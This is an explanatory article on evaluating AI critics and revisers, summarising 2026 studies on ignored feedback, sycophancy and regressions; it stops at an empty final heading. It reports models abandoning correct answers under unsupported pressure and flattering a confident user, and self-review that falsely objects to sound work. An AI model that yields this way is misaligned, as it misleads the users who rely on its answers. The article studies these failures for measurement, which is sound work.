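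A correct critique of a factual answer may not contain the fact needed to fix it. Llama-4-Scout, the solver, chose wheat when asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The critic told it to review the history and find the crop that came first, but didn't name the crop because that would have given away the answer. The solver chose wheat again, and Jiang and colleagues present this as an example of resistance to feedback. The solver did fail to act on the message that wheat was wrong, but if it had learned that wheat came first, the critique gave it no fact to correct that error.

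The word "resistance" therefore seems to cover at least two of the five causes, ignored advice and failed attempts, and the 62.8% to 100% range doesn't distinguish between them. A tester could do so by giving the solver the repair as a separate task, such as adding the two base-16 numbers. If the solver can do that but still doesn't correct its original answer, inability is a poor explanation.

### Feedback that a program guarantees

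A later study removed the remaining doubt about the quality of the feedback by having a program write it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested 19 models on three kinds of writing task, with 480 cases of each. (The first authors of the two studies share a surname but are different people.) The kinds were:

- exact length, where the text must have a precise number of words and keep certain words or phrases;
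- lexical, where certain words must appear, sometimes at a given position or at the end of a given sentence;
- compositional, where the text must have a set number of sentences and also avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a length limit.

After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, for instance that the text was seven words too long and lacked one of the required phrases. The same rules decided whether the draft had succeeded, so the feedback was correct and complete by construction. Each model wrote its own first draft and could revise it up to eight times. The table shows the percentage of cases in which seven of the models met every requirement:

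| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, one revision | Exact length, eight revisions | Lexical, eight revisions | Compositional, eight revisions | Mean after eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 25.1 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
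| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 3.1 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

With the same kind of feedback, mean success ranged from 17.4% to 99.8% across models. Model size does not explain the ranking very well, since Llama 3.1 8B did better overall than the 70B Llama model and much better than Qwen3 32B.

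Better first drafts do not explain Llama 3.1 8B's higher success rate either. In another test on 240 exact-length cases, different models revised identical drafts. When revising Llama's drafts, Llama itself succeeded in 76.2% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 33.8%, Qwen3 14B in 17.1% and GLM-4 9B in 12.9%. Llama succeeded in 81% to 85% of cases when revising the other three models' drafts, while those models succeeded in 8% to 25% when revising their own. Llama led by at least 42 percentage points in every comparison.

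Even the message format can greatly affect how well a reviser performs. When Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the exact-length tasks as plain text instead of in its usual chat format, its success rate fell from 79.0% to 47.7%. A tester who made that mistake would have underestimated the reviser and every critic judged by its revisions.

### What the near-perfect scores settle

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 show that language models can act on correct feedback. When the requirements are clear and the report is complete, the best models almost always succeed within eight revisions. The results for the older solvers in *Feedback Friction* may therefore not apply to current models, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. A model that can meet a word count, which takes no specialist knowledge, may still be unable to repair a proof.

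The scores are much weaker evidence about open-ended criticism. A reviser told to "delete seven words" knows what to do and when it is done. If a critic writes that the third section of an essay is unconvincing, the reviser has to work out what the critic means, decide whether the critic is right, find a better argument, and judge when to stop. The critic may also have missed a more serious problem elsewhere. Jiang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks don't cover subjective goals or incomplete feedback.

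To succeed in their study, a text also only had to be the exact length and keep three to five words or phrases, so a model could succeed while making the text worse. No model revised without the program's report, so any gains in the final scores can't be attributed to the report.

The early rounds are perhaps more relevant to testing critics, because many trials allow only one revision. After one revision, GPT-5.6 Sol had met the requirements in 32.4% of the exact-length cases, so a single-revision trial would have recorded failure about two thirds of the time, even with perfect feedback and one of the best revisers available. Some of those failures may have been near misses, because a text cut from forty words too long to one word too long would still have scored zero.

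### Ignoring a request and overdoing it

We can see how a reviser fails at changing a text's length because the requested change and the actual change are both numbers. Jiang, Liu and colleagues took fixed texts and asked ten models to add or remove 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words. They plotted each model's typical change in length against the change requested. A perfect reviser would add ten words when asked to add ten, so its curve would be a straight diagonal line. The real curves had quite different shapes, but each model's curve was similar on a second set of texts.

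The results for four of the models on the second set were as follows. Both 8B models appear before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The categories overlap because an edit can go in the right direction but overshoot so far that the error grows.

| Model | Right direction | Length unchanged | Error grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before tuning | 30.7% | 46.2% | 51.2% |
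| Llama 3.1 8B, after tuning | 90.1% | 5.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, before tuning | 39.1% | 35.9% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, after tuning | 47.4% | 49.8% | 14.2% |

After tuning, Qwen3 8B did less damage than before, but it left the length unchanged half the time. Untuned Llama more often changed the length and made things worse. A tester who saw only the failures would find it hard to tell the two apart, although the first is closer to not acting on the advice and the second to acting on it unsuccessfully. Qwen3 30B-A3B was the clearest case of inaction. It typically left the length unchanged when asked for anything from removing 10 words to adding 20.

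These curves come from single revisions and predict longer runs only moderately well. Using each model's own curve instead of a shared one reduced the average prediction error from 17.45 words to 15.54. For six of the nine models compared, predicting no change in length was more accurate than using the model's own curve.

### Going back to earlier outputs

Models that failed often repeated an earlier draft exactly. This happened at least once in 84.8% of the failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of the failed lexical runs and 90.2% of the failed compositional runs. In 71.2% of the failed compositional runs, the last three drafts were identical, even though the program had listed the remaining violations each time.

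Among exact-length runs that were still unsuccessful after four revisions, the odds of later success were about 95% lower if the model had repeated itself throughout than if it had not repeated itself at all. This comparison adjusts for how far each draft still was from its target, but it doesn't show that repetition caused the failures.

More rounds of revision seldom helped. Jiang, Liu and colleagues continued 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded, 10 of them by Llama 3.1 8B.

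They also tried deleting the earlier drafts and feedback when a model repeated itself, leaving only the task, the current draft and the current report. On exact-length tasks, this made Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B more likely to write something new, by 42 and 49 percentage points. Final success rose much less, from 9 to 18 of 83 cases for Llama and from 4 to 10 of 120 for GLM. With other models and tasks, the same deletion sometimes made repetition more likely.

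### Why seeing a failure can encourage another

A model may repeat a failed attempt partly because the attempt is still in its context. Gumaan (2026) studied this in *Feedback That Backfires*, using six very small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models acted as agents, calling tools to do things like look up a contact or create a calendar event. When a call fails, the software around an agent normally adds the call and its error message to the transcript and prompts the model to continue.

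Gumaan measured how this changes the probability that the model will write the failed call again:

corrective gain = log P(failed call, before the attempt) − log P(failed call, after the attempt and its error message)

For all six models, the record of the failure made a repeat more likely. Gumaan compared the failed call with three alternatives, including the correct call, and found that the failed call's average share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards.

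To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without revealing whether it had worked. The rise in probability then splits into two parts:

- the copying effect, which is the rise from having the call in the transcript with a neutral reply;
- the effect of meaning, which is any further change when an error message replaces the neutral reply.

Copying accounted for 83% of the rise. Language models are good at continuing patterns in the text before them. When the words they are writing match an earlier passage, some of their internal components raise the probability of whatever came next in that passage. Once the model begins a call to the same tool, the failed call supplies a ready-made continuation. The error message does little to oppose this, and on tool calls it even made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it mentioned the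 tool and the faulty detail again. (Gumaan inferred copying from these probabilities and did not examine the components themselves.)

More detailed error messages made no clear difference, but messages that quoted the failed call made a repeat more likely. This could matter for critiques, because critics often quote the passage they object to, and the reviser usually sees the whole draft as well. However, Gumaan did not test critiques of prose, and the effect was weaker in the larger models of the same family. Extending the trend suggests the effect would vanish at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan advises against using the extrapolation as a prediction.

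In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B worked through 24 tasks on its own, with different ways of handling failed calls:

| Handling of a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and its error message | 31% | 42% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Delete all record of the failure | 80% | 33% |
| Replace the call with a short description of the error | 16% | 33% |
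| Keep the call, but block the model from writing it again | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failure was the worst option because the model always output its most probable words, so when given the same text as before, it repeated the mistake. The deletions by Jiang, Liu and colleagues differed because they left the current draft and the report on it in place.

With so few tasks, the smaller differences could be chance, including the instruction's effect on repetition. It is unclear why the model solved more tasks with the instruction. Blocking repeats clearly worked as intended, but the model solved no more tasks than before. It made new mistakes instead, and 18% of its actions were ordinary prose where the software expected a call.

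## Revisers that follow wrong or needless criticism

Some revisers treat any criticism as an order to change something, so they replace a right answer with a wrong one when a critic objects. Researchers usually study this as sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with whoever is talking to them.

A test that uses only faulty drafts cannot show whether a reviser follows false criticism of sound ones. It also cannot distinguish a careful critic, which objects only when something is wrong, from one that objects to everything. If both use the same words, their critiques of the faulty drafts will be identical, and so will the revisions. They differ only on sound drafts, where the careful critic approves and the other makes a false claim. The test therefore also needs sound drafts and false critiques of them.

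Resistance to criticism is also a poor target on its own. *Are You Sure?* (2023), an early experiment on challenging models' answers, notes that a "stubborn" model that never changed its mind would get the ideal score on its main measure. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this by measuring both the share of satisfied requirements an agent keeps after mistaken criticism and the share of broken ones it fixes after valid criticism. The average of the two is called balanced accuracy. An agent that ignores all feedback keeps 100% and fixes none, so it scores 50%.

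### A chemistry model told that it was wrong

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. They then gave it 5,000 test reactions and followed each answer with a message. The message was the same whether the answer was right or wrong, so it contained no information about the chemistry. These are the results for the fully trained model, which got 41.6% of its first answers right:

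| Message after the first answer | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Neutral request to review it | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| There may be an issue with it | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| An evaluator marked it incorrect | 30.1% | 5.8% |
| The answer is incorrect | 32.3% | 6.4% |
| None (a fresh attempt instead) | 25.1% | 17.4% |

Aneesh and colleagues tested a model after each of its three stages of training. When told its answer was incorrect, the model abandoned between 22% and 32% of its right answers, depending on the stage, and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. The final stage, which trained it to prefer its right answers to its wrong ones, raised its accuracy but also raised the share of right answers it abandoned, from 21.5% to 32.3%. After that stage, its balanced accuracy when told it was incorrect was about 37%, well below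 what it would have scored by keeping every answer.

The last row of the table suggests that lack of ability does not fully explain the low rescue rate. A fresh attempt corrected nearly three times as many wrong answers as the criticism did, and lost fewer right ones. After the two earlier stages, however, fresh attempts lost more right answers than criticism did. The chat software removed the model's earlier reasoning and left only its answer to reconsider, which may have made the model easier to sway. Aneesh and colleagues also trained a much stronger model with 27 billion parameters, but did not test how it responds to feedback.

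Other models have also seemed easier to mislead than to correct. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers. The models lost 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were split and 62.9% when all six agreed on a wrong answer. Unanimous agreement on the right answer had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

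But part of that contrast comes from the baseline, because the split peers favoured the right answer by three votes to one over each wrong option. The models also differed widely, which the average doesn't show. Qwen2.5-7B almost always went along with unanimous peers, abandoning 95.5% of its right answers when the peers were wrong and correcting 98.2% of its wrong answers when the peers were right. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4% and corrected 5.0%.

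### A critic that always objects

Suppose a critic tells the reviser that every draft is incorrect, without reading any of them. If the reviser is the fully trained chemistry model, its recovery rate (the share of wrong drafts it corrects) is 6.4% and its harm rate (the share of right drafts it spoils) is 32.3%. For 1,000 drafts, the results would be:

| Set of drafts | Right at the start | Repaired | Broken | Net change |
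|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts only | 0 | 64 | 0 | +64 |
| Hard problems | 50 | 61 | 16 | +45 |
| The chemistry test | 416 | 37 | 134 | −97 |
| Easy problems | 950 | 3 | 307 | −304 |

The critic appears to raise accuracy by 4.5 points on the hard problems, but the same message lowers it by 30 points on the easy ones. Revisers correct 6.4% of wrong drafts after the message and make 32.3% of right drafts wrong, so the net change is zero when the share of right drafts is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 32.3), or about 16.5%. Comparing the result with the neutral request to review, instead of with the draft, only lowers this share to about 13.8%, so the critic would still appear helpful on hard problems when compared with a control without criticism.

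The calculation assumes that the reviser is equally easy to sway on hard and easy problems, which is probably false. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), a study of commercial models from three companies, the effect of a user's opposing opinion was about 40 percentage points larger on moral questions that a model answered inconsistently than on those it always answered the same way. If the chemistry model is similar, it would lose fewer than 307 right answers on the easy problems. But the critic would still do net harm there unless the harm rate fell below about 0.3%.

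A critic can help by approving sound drafts, a benefit that a recovery rate cannot measure. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes a test in which five models were told truthfully whether each of their answers was right, but not what the right answer was. The models kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers, which accounted for much of the improvement over unaided reflection. How often they corrected wrong answers varied by model.

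### Yielding and updating

An objection that contains no argument can still help a reviser that checks its work. Huang and Zhang also gave models arithmetic problems, challenged their answers, and compared the results with otherwise identical conversations without the challenge. When a user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, by 51 percentage points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily, by 16.5 points.

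This is probably because Sonnet redid the calculation. Without a challenge, 15% of its replies contained written working. Under four of the six politely worded challenges, 70% to 91% did, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku usually changed its answer without showing any new working. A single figure for how often a model changes its answer would combine these two behaviours.

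Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separate them by giving the model different kinds of message:

- Unsupported yielding is the share of initially right answers that become wrong after a user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure.
- Rational updating is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after the model receives a note with real evidence.

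They measured both on four sets of questions and also tried presenting the evidence as the user's own opinion. The averages were:

| Model | Yielded | Updated on a reference note | Updated on the same text as a user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

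Qwen3-8B yielded to pressure about a quarter as often as Llama-3.1-8B but updated on evidence almost as often, so a model can resist pressure without ignoring evidence. Training a model to do this seems hard, though. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its right answers under pressure, its yielding on a fact-checking task fell by 32.9 points, but its updating on reference notes fell by 53.7 points.

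This kind of training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task. In nine of those 12, it also reduced at least one kind of updating, sometimes by only one to three points. There were clear exceptions. On one set of factual questions, for example, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 41.9 points less and updated about 10 points more. Training for both goals at once worked better, but in seven of the 16 combinations the model still failed to improve on both. The two behaviours may be hard to separate because they rely on many of the same components. On one task, between 32 and 45 of the 50 artificial neurons most involved in yielding were also among the 50 most involved in updating, depending on the model.

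Because the notes always supported the right answer, this evidence can't distinguish a rational model from one that believed every note it saw. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested false arguments on Qwen3.5-27B, using multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. The model lost 5.2% of its right answers when it got no advice, 27.6% when another participant named a wrong option, and 40.2% when the participant also gave a false but persuasive argument. Training a reviser to respond to evidence could therefore make it more vulnerable to a critic that argues persuasively for a wrong answer.

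Ni also found a trade-off that involved no training. When the model could see its own earlier reasoning before it read the advice, a bare wrong claim turned only 1.9% of its right answers wrong. But a bare correct claim fixed only 23.3% of its wrong answers, down from 80.2%.

### Rewarding good changes and punishing bad ones

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, tried to train models to make good changes without also making bad ones. During training, a model answers a science question, receives a message that is hostile, neutral or supportive, and answers again. The tone is random, because a model that heard only hostile messages could learn that criticism always means "change the answer". The reward depends on what happened to the answer:

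- +1.0 if it went from wrong to right;
- +0.6 if it stayed right;
- −0.1 if it stayed wrong;
- −1.0 if it went from right to wrong.

The reward is 1.6 higher when a model keeps a right initial answer than when it loses it, and 1.1 higher when it fixes a wrong initial answer than when it leaves it wrong. The reward therefore discourages breaking a right answer more strongly than it encourages fixing a wrong one, while an ordinary reward for the final answer would weight the two equally.

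Averaged over tests in chemistry, biomedicine and earth science, the results for Qwen3.5-9B were as follows, in percentages of all questions:

| Training | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 2.68 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.89 | 3.72 |
| ReCrit's reward | 8.11 | 1.68 |
| ReCrit's reward, plus a second model that settles the final answer | 13.54 | 4.58 |

Rewarding only the final answer made the model change its answers more often, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, with almost no net benefit. ReCrit's reward raised the recovery rate from about 5% to 15% and lowered the harm rate from about 6% to 4%.

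The full system did best overall, but it lost more right answers than the untrained model. Its second model reads the question and the candidate answers, then reasons briefly before deciding, so part of the final improvement may come from another attempt at the problem. The messages also gave no reasons, so these results don't show that ReCrit teaches a model to judge whether a detailed critique is right.

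### The verdict or the reasons

A real critique usually contains both a verdict and some reasons for it. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, varied them separately, using questions about cause and effect. GPT-4o read another model's reasoning and wrote a critique of it without access to the correct answer. Some critiques addressed causal mistakes, such as overlooking a common cause of two events, while others were similar in length but avoided causal terms. In some conditions, the reviser also read that its earlier answer was incorrect. The results for GPT-4 Turbo as the reviser were:

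| Feedback | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% |
| "Incorrect", with no critique | 81.8% | 30.6% |
| Causal critique alone | 55.9% | 0% |
| Non-causal critique alone | 34.5% | 0% |
| Causal critique plus "incorrect" | 84.7% | 10.2% |

The verdict seems to have caused the losses. GPT-5.2 also lost no right answers after a critique alone, but it lost 30.0% after the bare verdict and 27.1% after the verdict with a causal critique. However, each condition had only about 49 right answers, so a true loss rate of up to about 6% could still have produced no losses. The GPT-5.2 results are also hard to interpret because its error rate on these questions rose from 3.7% in February to about 99% in April, possibly because OpenAI changed the model.

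It would be tempting to remove verdicts from critiques altogether, but GPT-4 Turbo corrected far fewer errors without one. (That benefit may be smaller on other tasks. These questions call for a yes-or-no conclusion, so "incorrect" nearly gives away the answer.)

The reasons can also do harm, as they did in Ni's experiment, although GPT-4o was trying to find real weaknesses and Ni's false arguments were written to make a wrong option as persuasive as possible. Ni's results also confirm that wording matters when the claim stays the same. On questions that Qwen3.5-27B otherwise almost never missed, a hesitant note from another participant naming a wrong option raised its error rate from 0.9% to 6.6%. A confident note from the organiser of the session, in the same place, raised it to 49.9%. A critic that sounds confident may therefore do more damage than an equally inaccurate critic that hedges.

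### Blaming the critic or the reviser

If a critic calls a sound draft wrong and the reviser spoils it, both have made a mistake. The critic made a false claim, which would have been false even if the reviser had ignored it. The reviser believed the claim without checking it properly. A harm rate combines the two:

share of sound drafts spoiled by false criticism = share falsely criticised × share of those that the reviser then spoils

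For example, if a critic wrongly objects to 10% of sound drafts and the reviser follows 30% of those objections, the pair spoils 3% of sound drafts. A critic that wrongly objects to 30% of sound drafts, paired with a reviser that follows 10% of those objections, spoils the same share. The first pair needs a more sceptical reviser and the second needs a more accurate critic, but their revision scores could be identical.

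To tell them apart, a tester can measure each role separately. For the critic, the tester counts false objections to drafts known to be sound, whatever the reviser does about them. For the reviser, the tester writes a fixed set of critiques, some true and some false, and gives every reviser the same ones:

| Draft | Critique | What a good reviser does |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | False objection | Keeps the draft |
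| Sound | Neutral request to review | Keeps the draft |
| Faulty | True objection | Fixes the fault |
| Faulty | Neutral request to review | Fixes the fault if it can find it |

The neutral requests are needed because a reviser may spoil or repair some drafts without any criticism, as the chemistry model did. The true and false objections should also sound equally confident. Otherwise the reviser could score well just by responding to tone.

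The choice of reviser also affects comparisons between critics. A very sceptical reviser ignores false objections, so a careless critic can look as safe as a careful one. A credulous reviser acts on those objections, which exposes them but exaggerates the damage they would do to a reviser that checks. Anyone who plans to use a particular critic and reviser together should therefore test them as a pair, on a mix of sound and faulty drafts like the one they will meet in use.

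## New faults introduced while criticised ones are fixed

A critique can be right, and the reviser can fix exactly the fault it describes, and the revision may still be no better than the draft because something else broke along the way. A new fault of this kind, in a part of the work that was sound before, is a collateral regression. (Software engineers call any change that breaks a working feature a regression.)

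Revisions often introduce new faults while fixing the criticised ones. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five research agents, AI systems that search the web and write long reports. A simulated user pointed out one thing each report had missed, and the agents supplied it more than 90% of the time. But they dropped or weakened an average of 31% of the points the report had already covered. For four of the five agents, the revised reports covered less than the drafts on all three sets of questions.

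Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, found something similar when they had a model compare 842 revisions with the feedback that prompted them. In 44% of cases the revision addressed every point raised, but many of those revisions still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. This happened mostly on tasks with many separate requirements, and less often in coding.

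### How a repair breaks something else

A reviser often rewrites far more than the critique requires. Unless it has an editing tool, a language model revises by rewriting the whole work, so it can change any line. *PreciseCoder* (2026), a paper on training models to debug precisely, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex passed 76% of the tasks in a debugging benchmark, but that only 40% of the lines it edited needed editing. Needless edits are often harmless, though. The same paper describes edit size as only weakly correlated with whether the program passes its tests.

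A rewrite can also lose a requirement that nobody had criticised. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), agents saw examples of their failures and then rewrote their "playbook", the instructions they follow when answering questions. The new playbooks fixed 28% of the 37 answers that were originally wrong and broke 31% of the 143 that had been right, for an average loss of 19 points. More than half of the broken answers failed on form. The original playbook required short reasoning and a final answer line in a set format. With the new playbooks, the agent often ran out of space before answering, used a different format, or left out the answer line.

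Excessive repair is another cause, and the best evidence on how common it is comes from programming. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 542 short Python tasks, each with eight turns. The model wrote a function, then had to add features such as input validation, support for more kinds of input, and storage of past results for reuse, while preserving everything from earlier turns. The researchers reran the original tests after each turn. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of tasks ended with fewer tests passing than at the start. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 90.2% to 72.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 76.1% to 31.6%.

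The researchers then labelled 384 failures by hand:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| New code conflicted with earlier code | 55.7% |
| The model forgot an earlier requirement or detail | 21.1% |
| The first version was already wrong | 12.5% |
| The code had grown too complex, or the model left part of it out | 10.7% |

About half of the conflicts were cases of "over-guarding", where the model was asked to reject bad input and added a check that also rejects valid input. These turns added requirements and were not critiques, so the rates may not carry over to revision. But a critic who complains that a function doesn't validate its input is asking for the same edit.

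A short, sensible edit can introduce a fault elsewhere. Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, describe a case from a Java library that runs commands on other computers. One function escaped special characters (marked them so that Windows would treat them as ordinary text). Another specified which characters the rest of the program still had to handle, including the percent sign. A developer changed the first function so that it also escaped percent signs, which is standard practice. The fault was in the second function, which the developer hadn't updated, so the program then escaped every percent sign twice.

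### Drift, and how people revise

A model may also pull the work towards what it would have written anyway. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tested this by having five models and a group of crowdworkers answer questions and then revise the answers without a critique. On multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, the crowdworkers improved from 83.0% to 88.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 82.9% to 81.5% and the other models hardly changed. When guessing a film reviewer's rating from the review, the crowdworkers reduced their average squared error by 18%, while every model's error rose, by 5% to 29%.

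People revised less often than the models, but a larger share of their changes were improvements. The models made about as many harmful changes as helpful ones.

The researchers also had models and people revise each other's answers. On the film ratings, the models mostly made other models' answers worse but improved people's answers, which were less accurate to begin with. Drift towards the model's usual answer would explain both results, since it helps when the original is worse than that answer and hurts when it is better, though the researchers say other explanations are possible. If drift is the cause, a strong model could improve a weak writer's draft just by making it more like its own work, and a tester without a direct revision for comparison would credit the critic.

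Part of the gap between people and models came from the prompt, which asked the reviser to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. When a different prompt told the models to change a film rating only if they found a specific error, they revised much less and did less harm, but still some. It is unclear how far the result applies when the reviser has a critique to work from.

### Counting repairs and breakages

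To detect faults introduced by a revision, a tester runs every check on both the draft and the revision, then reports separately which checks changed from fail to pass and which changed from pass to fail. Rerunning only the checks that the draft failed would miss the new faults.

The function that opens files in /safedir shows why one score is not enough. The critic has warned about similarly named folders and symlinks. Suppose a reviser rewrites the function like this:

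```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.realpath(os.path.join("/safedir", path))
    if os.path.commonpath([full, "/safedir"]) != "/safedir":
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

This fixes both faults. But the reviser also added os.path.join, which changes how the function treats a bare file name. The draft looked for the file in the program's working directory, while the new version always looks in /safedir. A fifth test reveals the problem. The table also includes the earlier one-line repair, which only replaced startswith() with commonpath.

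| File requested | Correct behaviour | Draft | One-line repair | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | open | pass | pass | pass |
| /etc/passwd | refuse | pass | pass | pass |
| /safedir_old/keys.txt | refuse | fail | pass | pass |
| /safedir/link, a symlink to /etc/passwd | refuse | fail | fail | pass |
| june.txt, while working in /safedir/reports | open | pass | pass | fail |

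The draft passes three of five tests and both revisions pass four, so each has a revision gain of 0.2. The critique was equally good in both cases, but the one-line repair fixed one fault and broke nothing, while the rewrite fixed two and broke one. The recovery rate (here, the share of failed tests that now pass) is 1 out of 2 for the repair and 2 out of 2 for the rewrite. The harm rate (the share of passed tests that now fail) is 0 out of 3 for the repair and 1 out of 3 for the rewrite.

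For prose, a list of things the work should contain can take the place of tests. Chen and colleagues define a break rate this way:

break rate = criteria whose score fell ÷ criteria at least partly covered before

The break rate also needs a control. When the user said only "Please reflect on your current report and revise it", it averaged about 13% across the five agents. Subtracting that from the 31% seen with specific feedback leaves about 18 points that depend on the feedback itself. Noise in the AI judge may account for some of both figures, but it should be similar in each.

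When there are several rounds of revision, the checks should include earlier repairs. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research agent satisfied 90% of the user's requests in its second draft. By the fourth draft, only 66% of all requests up to that point were still satisfied, even though the earlier feedback remained available to the agent.

### Precise criticism and formal specifications

If revisers break things by changing too much, criticism that pinpoints the fault might help. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, using tasks where a model translates a problem from English into a formal specification, which a program called a solver then works through. A specification can run without errors and still describe the wrong problem.

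In one condition, the model reviewed its own specification, listed the mistakes it saw, and rewrote it. In the other, fixed rules and extra solver runs produced a deterministic diagnosis, and the model only rewrote the specification. Across four models and five benchmarks, repairs based on the model's own diagnosis broke 1,006 of 8,559 initially correct specifications (11.8%), while repairs based on the deterministic diagnosis broke 110 of 8,528 (1.3%).

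In one bus-scheduling problem, the model fixed a fault after a deterministic method helped locate it. The specification required a driver for each of the jobs numbered 1 to 24, but the data used the numbers 0 to 23, with 0 as a placeholder. The solver reported that the problem had no solution and pointed to job 24, but did not show what needed changing. The model's own review wrongly identified the 0 as the cause, and its repair failed. The deterministic method removed blocks of requirements one at a time and found that the problem became solvable without the block requiring every job to be covered. It also reported the range of numbers in the data. The model then repaired the fault.

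Precision does not explain all of the gap between 11.8% and 1.3%, however. A correct specification usually has nothing to fix, so most of the breakages behind the 11.8% probably came from revisers following false criticism. In the logic tests, two Claude models reviewing their own work found fault with 90.6% of the correct specifications.

The deterministic method had a second safeguard, an acceptance check that kept a rewrite only if it ran properly and had fewer diagnosed errors. This mattered because the rules wrongly flagged 42.6% of the correct specifications in the logic tests. The check rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have broken a correct specification. On one set of logic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 77.1% with no repair, 77.0% with deterministic diagnosis but no acceptance check, and 89.4% with both.

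The check also did little by itself, raising accuracy by only 1.1 points on average when added to self-review. Vaccarino and colleagues conclude that the diagnosis repairs wrong specifications and the check protects correct ones, which fits these results. Precise criticism that locates the fault seems to help a lot when something is wrong, but a reviser can still introduce new faults while acting on it.

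Much of this damage would not show up in net scores. On the logic tests, self-review by Haiku gained 148 right answers and lost 148 compared with no repair, a net change of zero. The full deterministic method gained 275 and lost 29.

### Vague critics and careless revisers

The evidence is mixed on whether vague criticism, such as "The structure is confusing", leads to more new faults than specific criticism. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, vaguer feedback went with more damage. Playbooks lost 19.0 points when the agent had seen specific failures, 38.4 when it knew only that some category was weak, and 35.4 when it had no evidence, though the last two groups together contained only nine playbooks. The research agents, however, broke much more after a specific request than after a general invitation to reflect.

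Perhaps the difference arises because an agent told to reflect on a report can decide that it is mostly fine and leave it alone, while an agent asked for new material has to write something. Chen and colleagues suggest that specific targets lead to more aggressive edits. Oddly, the break rate fell when the feedback named several missing points instead of one.

The reviser was responsible for most of the new faults in this comparison. After one specific request, OpenAI's research agent broke 29.6% of the points it had covered, and coverage fell by 3.7 points. When a separate model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, revised the agent's reports in response to the same kind of feedback, it broke 10.7%, and coverage rose by 5.1 points. A critic judged by these revisions would look harmful with the first reviser and helpful with the second.

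Some breakages are still the critic's fault. If a function is supposed to accept numbers written as text, and the critic recommends rejecting every input that isn't a number, a reviser that follows the advice will break the function. A tester can tell whose fault a breakage is by checking whether it follows from a change the critic asked for. The os.path.join in the /safedir rewrite doesn't, so it counts against the reviser.

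### Remedies, and what they do to the test

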